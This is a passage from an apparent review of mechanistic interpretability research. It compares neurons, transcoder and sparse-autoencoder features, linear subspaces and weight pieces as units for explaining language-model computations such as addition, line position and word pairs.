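Each group was tested by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's most likely answer in ways that fitted the group's label. For instance, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

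The researchers already knew which groups to look for, left 234 neurons out of the diagram, and reported only one steering strength per group. The experiment therefore shows that neurons can reproduce the feature-based account, but not that the account covers most of the circuit. A test of one "say a capital" neuron is more convincing because it used 50 questions and a range of steering strengths. Steering that neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

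They also looked for neurons like Haiku's last-digit features, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For every last digit, at least one neuron's attribution separated sums ending in that digit from other sums with an AUC of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1 if the attribution was lower for those sums. (AUC is the chance that a random example from one group scores higher than one from the other, so 0.5 means no separation.) As a check, they searched for neurons that track the remainder on division by 3, 7 or 9, and found none that did much better than chance.

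One of the neurons for sums ending in 7 had an automatically generated description that referred to years such as 2017 and 1797 in passages about US presidents, with no mention of addition. A neuron's role in arithmetic can therefore be part of a broader role, as with the Haiku feature that was active in both sums and journal citations.

### Transcoder features that match a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, searched for neurons among the features of existing transcoders. To compare the two, they needed a single input direction for each gated neuron, which has both a gate vector $g_n$ and an up vector $u_n$. When the gate reading is large, SiLU has little effect, and the neuron's activation is close to the product of its two readings. The direction in which the activation rises fastest is then

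$$\nabla h_n \approx (u_n \cdot x)\,g_n + (g_n \cdot x)\,u_n$$

If the readings are similar in size, this points roughly along $u_n + g_n$ when the up reading is positive and along $u_n - g_n$ when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative ones.

They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder is similar to one of a neuron's two input directions and its decoder is similar to the same neuron's output vector. They measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and use a threshold of 0.7 in most tests and 0.6 in others. The residual stream in Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these matches are not accidental. But a similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees,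 so about half of a feature direction's squared length can be perpendicular to the neuron's direction.

They examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table gives the percentage of neuron features in five of them, using the 0.7 threshold.

| Model | Share of dictionary, second half of layers | Share of active features, first half | Share of active features, second half |
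|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (sparser version) | 7.2 | 22 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7 | 22 | 55 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4 | 46 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1 | 24 | 34 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8 | 26 | 14 |

Neuron features are usually a small part of the dictionary, but they make up much of what is active because they fire more than ten times as often as other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that these features account for over half of the activity in late layers. Averaged over the second half of each model, their share is over half in seven of the 13 transcoders and ranges from 14% to 59% across all of them. At a single layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with the looser threshold, the range is 38% to 83%.

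Features with weights similar to a neuron's usually behaved like that neuron. In a sample of features whose decoders matched a neuron, when the input directions of the feature and neuron had a similarity above 0.85, the neuron's activation predicted almost perfectly when the feature would fire. Below 0.5, it was only slightly better than guessing. The features were also more selective than the neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron.

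### Whether the other features follow the block's computation

A transcoder could reproduce an MLP block's output while depending on the input in a different way. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. For a transcoder, it is a sum over the active features, each with a decoder $d_f$ and an encoder $w_f$. For the MLP block, it is a sum over neurons:

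$$J_{\text{transcoder}} = \sum_f d_f w_f^\top, \qquad J_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_n v_n (\nabla h_n)^\top$$

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3. With the neuron features alone it was still 0.3, while with all the other features together it was only about 0.05. The pattern was similar in other layers, except for the last few.

Since the block's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons, this test might seem to favour neuron features automatically. However, the overlap between one feature and the whole block is

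$$\sum_n (d_f \cdot v_n)(w_f \cdot \nabla h_n)$$

so a feature that stood for a group of neurons with similar inputs and outputs could score well without closely matching any one of them. The low score of the other features is therefore real evidence that most of them do not summarise the block's computation in this way. But 0.3 is not a close match either, and the Jacobian describes only very small changes to the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the transcoders respond correctly to larger interventions.

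### Features that return when training is repeated

If dictionary features were the model's own units, a second dictionary trained on the same model should contain them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of a single feature in the other run. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of features still appeared in only one. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so interpretability does not indicate that a feature will reappear in another run.

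Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same test to pairs of transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. When each transcoder had 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a counterpart in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features each, 22,000 had a counterpart, including 10,500 neuron features. At each size, roughly nine in ten neuron features had a counterpart, compared with 9% of the other features in the smaller transcoders and 1% in the larger ones.

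These transcoders used TopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the most active features. The result was very different with JumpReLU, the threshold function in the Haiku transcoder. In a JumpReLU dictionary of 262,000 features, 67,000 returned in the second run but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four in five of the stable features were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they cannot explain this group. Unless the training method produces these other stable features, they contradict the abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. Paulo and Belrose had also found that stability depends on the type of dictionary, with TopK less stable than an older design.

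In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, judged by decoders alone. The features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, but as a group they occupied much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different runs often choose different axes for the same space, which would be expected if some of the model's units were planes or curves. However, the shared subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole stream, so the finding does not identify any particular plane.

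The starting weights affected which features the TopK transcoders learned. Neuron features moved far from their random starting directions during training, while many other features stayed close to theirs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions instead, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. The training objective therefore leaves much of the encoder undetermined. This weakens any claim that the non-neuron features are the model's own units, but the number of neuron features also depends partly on how researchers trained the transcoder.

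### The addition features

The 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B allow a more direct comparison, because researchers already know what they do. Feucht and colleagues had selected neurons by how much of the output vector lies in the answer subspace, and Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same rule to select features from three transcoders for that layer. One transcoder, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, had 87 such features, the most of the three. Of these, 63 had decoders with a similarity above 0.7 to one of the neurons. The selected features also had the same periods as the neurons.

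They then subtracted groups of features from the block's output and measured accuracy on addition.

| Removed from layer 18 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3 |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6 |
| All 87 features | 30.6 |
| The 63 features most like neurons | 75.2 |
| The other 24 features | no noticeable change |

Removing the 87 features does almost as much damage as removing the 28 neurons, so the transcoder has captured most of the same mechanism. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the neuron features have strong causal effects and that the other 24 are probably artefacts of incomplete training. The first conclusion fits the table, but the second does not. Accuracy is 75.2% with the 63 neuron features removed and 30.6% with all 87 removed, so the other 24 do contribute. They probably carry a weaker copy of the signal, which matters only when the stronger one is missing. Necessity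 tests can miss such copies, as Heimersheim and Nanda described.

Matching decoders are also weaker evidence of copying here than elsewhere. In the idealised circle with five neurons, the output vectors are 72 degrees apart, so any direction in the plane is within 36 degrees of one of them and has a similarity of at least 0.81 to it. Even a feature that divided the circle differently from the neurons would therefore appear to match one of them. The activation patterns are better evidence. Across all sums of two numbers from 1 to 99, the activations of the 63 features had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of their matching neurons. Only ten of the other 24 features were active on these sums, and their patterns did not closely match any single neuron's.

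### The line-position features

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked in Gemma 3 4B for the features that Gurnee and colleagues had found in Haiku, which track position in a line of text. They wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at different widths and recorded how active each feature and neuron was at each position. They picked the eight features in layer 20 with the cleanest peaks. Seven of these each tracked a single neuron that peaked at about the same position, although one of the seven had weights that did not resemble its neuron's. The eighth had a broader peak that resembled the responses of hundreds of neurons.

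These were the clearest cases. Under a looser definition of a peak, 142 features across all layers qualified, and only 27 were neuron features. The number of characters also had a stronger causal effect in the first few layers than around layer 20, so the model may not use the count mainly in the matching neurons.

Still, ordinary neurons in Gemma divide up the line in much the same way as the overlapping ranges in Haiku, and the transcoder's penalty played no part in forming those neurons. This makes it less likely that the ranges in Haiku are a product of the sparsity penalty. At least some of the pieces are therefore present in the model, even if the curve is a shorter description of all of them.

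### What dictionaries find that neurons miss

The strongest evidence for dictionaries comes from specific word pairs such as "social security" and "public health". For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the single neuron or feature in the first six layers that best recognised it, then checked whether the text that most activated that unit contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%.

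Neurons carry information about word pairs, but only in combination. A classifier using the best eight neurons in a layer could recognise a pair in Gemma with an average AUC above 0.98. Researchers invented dictionaries for this situation. But the choice of dictionary matters a great deal. A plainer transcoder for Qwen reached only 2.6%, although it recognised the pairs equally well.

A smaller example comes from Gemma 3 4B translating the Russian word for "red", when three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One of the researchers' transcoders had features whose strongest responses were all to "red", and their decoders were close to weighted sums of a few neurons. For one of these features, a weighted sum of four neurons had a similarity of 0.85 to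 the decoder, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. But an independently trained transcoder for the same model mostly reproduced the mixed neurons, so a dictionary can separate meanings that neurons mix but does not always do so.

Dictionary features also remain interpretable over a wider range of activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts that activated each of two units and asked it which unit a further excerpt activated. The model did about as well for neurons as for features when the excerpts came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse for neurons when they came from the whole range. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared neurons with learned features after discarding weak activations, so its favourable result for neurons may not extend to weak activations.

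Transcoders are also better at reconstructing an MLP block's output. But neurons better preserved the whole model's predictions when the researchers kept only the most active ones and added a trained linear correction. The researchers take this as evidence that part of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison is uneven, because they trained the correction partly to preserve the model's predictions, whereas a standard transcoder is trained only to match the block's output.

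### Early layers, cross-layer transcoders and mixtures of experts

Neuron features are less common in early layers. In attribution graphs for nine transcoders, they made up at most a third of the features in the first third of the layers. The word pairs also come from these layers, so early neurons may mix more properties, and dictionaries may be more useful there.

Cross-layer transcoders are harder to judge. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. These features may describe connections the model does not have, as in the toy model discussed earlier. They may instead correctly summarise computation that the model spreads over several layers, in which case no single neuron should match them. The Jacobian tests did not cover these transcoders. Haiku's addition features came from a cross-layer transcoder,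 and Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot check whether its feature for "6 plus 9" corresponds to a neuron.

All 13 transcoders were for dense models, which use every neuron in a block on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs. Such models have far more neurons, which may be more specialised. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the word-pair test succeeded for 20.1% of the neurons chosen from its experts, close to the rate for the Qwen transcoder. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another mixture of experts, computes with sparse sets of neurons.

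### Whether a new dictionary removes heuristic neurons

In the one layer where the comparison between features and neurons is closest, the transcoder produced more detectors than there were neurons, with the same periods and mostly the same patterns of activity. Using a dictionary to separate the properties that neurons mix together therefore did not make the heuristics disappear in that layer. Elsewhere the answer is less certain. In the Llama 3.1 8B transcoder, neuron features make up only about a third of the active features in the second half of the model, where most of the heuristic neurons are. Nobody has checked whether using the other features would change the account of the range and digit-pattern neurons there.

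The agreement between neurons and transcoder features is also not fully independent, because a transcoder learns to imitate an MLP block and an obvious way to do that is to copy the block's neurons. Sparse autoencoders trained on the block's output provide a fairer test, since they receive only the sum of the neurons' contributions. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two of these on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, differing only in their random seeds. Only 4.4% of the features matched a neuron's output vector, even at a threshold of 0.5. But 83% of the matching features reappeared in the second run, compared with 1.2% of the rest. A method with no access to the neurons can therefore still pick out some of their output directions.

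This makes it hard to dismiss neurons as arbitrary axes, but it doesn't answer the geometric objection. A transcoder feature for one part of a circle still detects only that part, and a list of 87 such features is no closer to the rule "write the angle of the sum" than a list of 28 neurons. Dictionaries can make individual detectors more specific, as they did for "red". But to find a rule that covers many detectors, researchers have to study how the detectors are arranged, whether they start with neurons or features.

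## Whether any test favours one unit, and how to choose

Researchers who prefer one unit of analysis usually cite a test that it passes. That is a good argument only if wrong answers fail the test, and several popular tests let far too many pass.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether dictionary features are unique, complete (nothing missing) and atomic (not made of smaller features). Their main comparison used eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 features each, for one layer of GPT-2-small.

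They first added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the error in reconstructing the model's activity. The error should fall if a feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and rise if it duplicates information already there. They found many features of both kinds, so small dictionaries are incomplete. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768. The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher when this feature was active than when it was not, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary.

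Large dictionaries have a different problem, because the sparsity penalty favours combining features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, but a dictionary with nine can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own feature, so that one feature is active instead of two. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

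The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and it was trained to find sparse descriptions. So the result shows that people can describe the Einstein feature using smaller parts, but not that GPT-2 builds it from them. Still, researchers get different units when they change the size of the dictionary, and the training objective gives them no reason to prefer one size. Neurons don't have this problem, since the network determines the set of neurons. But many neurons are polysemantic, so they are not atomic either.

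### Thousands of readings of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to test every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits that gave the right answer by themselves, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed the logic gates that its neurons could be computing, requiring the gates to fit together from one layer to the next. There were 536 consistent readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. Swapping those neurons' activations between inputs had to change the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways to match neurons to intermediate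 results that met this requirement, with at least one for each algorithm.

A single neuron can support several readings. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If researchers count 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron computes OR, but if they count only 2 as "on", it computes AND. Both labels are correct, and "the neuron adds" covers both, but researchers who allow only logic gates can't use that description. Some of the 45,543 readings may therefore be partial descriptions of the same thing. Others do conflict, because they place the computation in different neurons.

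The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so a language model's many tasks might also limit the number of interpretations. Preferring the sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for many purposes, but it doesn't help show that heuristic neurons are an artefact. Showing that requires another description that is closer to what the model does, not just equally useful.

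### Maps flexible enough to find anything

Distributed alignment search, which located the sum in Llama's layer 18, looks for directions that carry a chosen variable. A more general version first transforms the activations with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. It then swaps some of the transformed coordinates between two prompts, *o* and *c*, and transforms the result back:

$$h = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_o),\,\phi(h_c))\big)$$

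If φ is a rotation, this is the same as the method used in Llama. But information might be stored in a more complicated way, which is a reason to allow other functions.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map φ is unrestricted, researchers can match almost any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that each layer retains enough information to identify the input, and that every possible output can be reached from some hidden state. An unrestricted map can treat every case separately and send each swap to a hidden state that produces the answer the algorithm requires, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

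Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With a flexible map, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

They found two partial safeguards. One was to use linear maps, which followed the model's ability more closely as it trained, although they sometimes scored higher than the model. The other was to test on new inputs, because the flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The evidence from Llama looks fairly good by these standards, because Feucht and colleagues used only 16 perpendicular directions and could move the answer between month questions and ordinary sums.

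Restricting the map to linear functions could in principle hide real mechanisms, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. Fourier features still count as linear because the sine and cosine of a number's angle lie along ordinary directions, even though the angle itself changes along a curve.

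But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linearity alone is not enough, because some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, the map made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were too limited for some tasks, but maps that added a further linear step were more likely to find false pathways.

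### Readable features in untrained models

Another common argument for a unit is that people or language models can describe what it responds to. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and they scored the description by how well it helped a language model recognise the text that activated the feature.

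In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network still receives a consistent vector for each word, so a dictionary can find readable features such as "fires on this word" even though the network has learned nothing.

In later layers, the trained model's features responded to a wider range of words, while those of the random models remained tied to one or a few, but the scores didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend random networks as a routine baseline. Their result also weakens other evidence based on readability, such as the odd-one-out test that Cao and colleagues used to compare weight pieces. Readable units are easier to work with, but this doesn't make them more likely to be mechanisms.

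### Two accounts of the same neurons

Causal effect is a stricter criterion than readability, but rival accounts can both pass causal tests, as happened in a dispute over small networks. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as one of those 120. The networks were given two shuffles and had to output the single shuffle equivalent to doing both in order. Mathematicians call this operation group multiplication, and modular addition is a simpler case of it.

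Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks represent each shuffle *a* as a matrix ρ(*a*) and multiply the matrices. The score for a candidate answer *c* is then

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes *c*, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. For the right answer, the three matrices cancel out and the score reaches its maximum. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is a cosine, as in the Clock.

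Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and concluded that its neurons follow local rules. For example, a neuron might check whether the top card ends up in fifth place. The first shuffle moves this card to some place *j*, and the second moves whatever is in place *k* to fifth place, so the card ends up fifth only if *j* and *k* are the same. The neuron assigns a different number to each place, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracts the number for *k* from the number for *j*, so the result is zero when the card ends up fifth.

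After ReLU, the neuron is active only when the total is positive, and a second neuron with the signs reversed is active only when the total is negative. If either is active, the card did not end up fifth. Detectors for all 25 combinations of starting and final places are enough to identify the complete shuffle. The set of shuffles that take a given card to a given place is called a coset.

These accounts resemble the two sides of the arithmetic debate, with crude detectors in one and geometry in the other. Stander and colleagues supported theirs with interventions. In 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the signs of both of a neuron's readings did no harm, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets each neuron also perform its partner's function, improved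 the network's predictions. They found no matrix multiplication in the networks, except in a very simple form that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then ran the same interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method. The results followed the same pattern, so the original results were only weak evidence for the coset account.

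Wu and colleagues propose instead that both earlier studies described individual neurons correctly but did not explain how they combine. In their account, the matrices permute a small set of vectors. For five cards, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. A neuron gives the same reading for every shuffle that moves a given vector to the same position, which explains the cosets.

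They compared the accounts by the accuracy each could guarantee. For each account, they built an idealised network that followed it exactly and calculated how far the right answer's score exceeded the others. They also calculated an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer's lead is larger than this limit, the real network must be right.

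For 100 networks, the coset account guaranteed an accuracy of 0%, while the combined account guaranteed 50.4% on average. Computing the combined account's guarantee took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds to test every input. This guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. In many of the failures, the researchers found that the network departed from their account, for example because it lacked neurons for some pairs.

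This is the most informative comparison of rival accounts so far, because a vague or mistaken explanation gives a poor guarantee and one that lists every case saves no time. But a guarantee of zero does not refute an account. Wu and colleagues had to turn the coset explanation into a calculation themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. The networks also had only one hidden layer, and a similar proof for a language model would be far harder. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies training on the same task, with a theoretical analysis of what two-layer networks learn from the complete table of products.

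The combined account did better because it specified both what each neuron does and how the neurons fit together geometrically, not because it replaced neurons with geometry. The account of the 28 addition neurons in Llama is similar.

### Counting the whole description

A rough count for Llama's layer 18 shows why it is difficult to compare descriptions by length. The layer has about 14,000 neurons, so someone who already has the model's weights can identify one neuron with 14 bits. Specifying a new direction in the residual stream takes 4,096 numbers. By this count, the list of 28 neurons is much shorter than a specification of the 11 directions in the geometric account, although it needs 28 rules instead of one.

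If researchers define the directions as combinations of the neurons' output vectors, each direction takes at most 28 numbers to specify, and the geometric account still needs only one rule. The shortest description therefore uses both neurons and directions.

Dictionaries do badly on this measure. The largest of the three transcoders for layer 18 has 131,000 features, each with an encoder and a decoder of 4,096 numbers. That is more than a billion numbers in total, about six times as many as in the MLP block it imitates. Even the 87 addition features take about 700,000 numbers. A transcoder can give a short description of what happens on one prompt, because few features are active, but it is a long description of the layer. Researchers who count only the active features leave out most of that length.

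### Stability and transfer

Learned features and weight pieces often change when researchers repeat the training that produces them. Neurons can't fail this test because they need no extra training, so passing it is little evidence in their favour. A fairer test is to retrain the language model itself and check which units reappear.

Research on small networks suggests that the method a network uses is more stable than the components that carry it out. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks drew on a common family of circuits, but which circuits a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. Hu and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models, where a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training while its components changed. If addition in Llama is like this, another training run might produce different neurons that write to similar planes.

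A pattern may also appear in every model because of the training data rather than how the models compute. Fu and colleagues, for example, found periodic spikes even in the raw frequencies of numbers in text.

Testing whether an explanation transfers to new inputs is more useful for identifying bad explanations than for choosing between good ones. Such tests showed that the flexible maps had memorised names. But in arithmetic, Naganna and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues found that explanations based on neurons and on geometry both pass some version of the test.

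### What multiplication errors add

A model's mistakes are useful evidence because researchers can count them without choosing an internal unit. *Close enough?* examines five small models' answers to 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from single-digit by single-digit to three-digit by four-digit.

The clearest pattern appeared in Qwen3.5-2B, which handles numbers one digit at a time and got 56.4% of the answers right. It wrote the wrong digit in the tens column 3,542 times, and 92.7% of these wrong digits had the same parity as the right one. If the right digit was 4, for example, the model was much more likely to write 6 than 5. Picking a wrong digit at random would match the parity 44% of the time, because four of the nine wrong digits have the same parity as the right one.

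A digit's remainders on division by 2 and by 5 together determine the digit, so these errors look as if the model got the remainder by 2 right and the remainder by 5 wrong. A model with a reliable wave of period 2 and a less reliable wave of period 5 would produce such errors, and so would a bag of heuristics with strong rules for odd and even digits. The pattern counts against accounts in which the model retrieves each digit as a whole, or in which most errors come from a carry that is off by one.

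Wen and colleagues attributed errors in addition to a noisy carry, but their formula predicted Qwen's two-digit multiplication errors worse than a constant error rate did. It may still apply to part of the task, since 64% and 85% of the errors in the two highest columns were off by one.

The parity effect was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5%, although that model was more accurate overall. It was absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, but these models answered fewer than 30% of the problems correctly, so the comparison is difficult. The evidence also comes only from the models' answers, with no interventions. A useful next step would be to find the neurons and the directions that carry parity in Qwen, predict how removing each would change the errors, and then remove them in turn. If the two predictions differed, the result would favour one of the accounts.

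### Choosing a unit in practice

The results of Arora and colleagues and of Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that any study of learned features should include neurons as a baseline. The fair comparison is with thresholded neurons, whose weak activations are set to zero, because dictionary features are already exactly zero on most inputs. If thresholded neurons perform as well, the dictionary adds computation and possible distortions for no clear gain.

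Neurons are also convenient for testing whether several parts can compensate for one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on the mouse motor cortex in which activity that prepares a movement recovered quickly after researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, but not after they silenced both. This showed that the two hemispheres are partly redundant and that either can restore the other. Silencing groups of heuristic neurons separately and then together could reveal similar redundancy.

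Dictionary features are most useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for, as with the character count in Haiku, or when they need specific meanings that single neurons don't capture, such as word pairs. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A finding that appears at only one size needs more evidence than one that appears at several.

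Geometric analysis suits quantities that researchers can name and vary, such as a sum or a position in a line. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to expect that the model stores the quantity linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do this. They also need to check that the model uses any shape they find, since Llama has a circle of months that it doesn't seem to use for adding months.

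The case for weight pieces is strongest when the goal is to change what a model has learned, because removing a piece leaves a network that people can run and test. Bushnaq and colleagues would also use adversarial ablation, which can expose effects that a single ablation pattern misses.

This advice treats units as tools. There are good reasons not to assume the more ambitious view that a model has one true set of features, each standing for a simple concept, and that a large enough dictionary would list them all. Concepts often have no natural smallest size. For example, "red" could be one feature or separate features for crimson, scarlet and so on. A computation may also need intermediate quantities that don't correspond to anything a person would name.

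A system can follow a rule without having a part that represents it. A coin-sorting machine with holes of different sizes groups coins by value, though none of its parts represents value. Similarly, many neurons could together add two numbers correctly without any neuron or feature representing the method. Researchers have found some clear features in Haiku, but this does not show that everything the model does relies on such features.

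The table matches common questions to a unit and the least checking that each needs.

| Question | Suitable unit | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the network does this answer depend on? | Neurons | Remove them, and compare with removing equally active neurons that lack the label |
| What is the model responding to in this text? | Dictionary features | Compare with thresholded neurons and a random network, then swap features and predict the new answer |
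| How does the model store a known quantity? | A linear subspace | Change the quantity on inputs with values left out of the fitting |
| Can one ability be removed without harming others? | Parameter subcomponents | Test on unrelated text, with adversarial ablation and a second training run |
| What method does the model use? | Neurons together with their geometry | Find an intervention or a type of error for which rival methods predict different answers |
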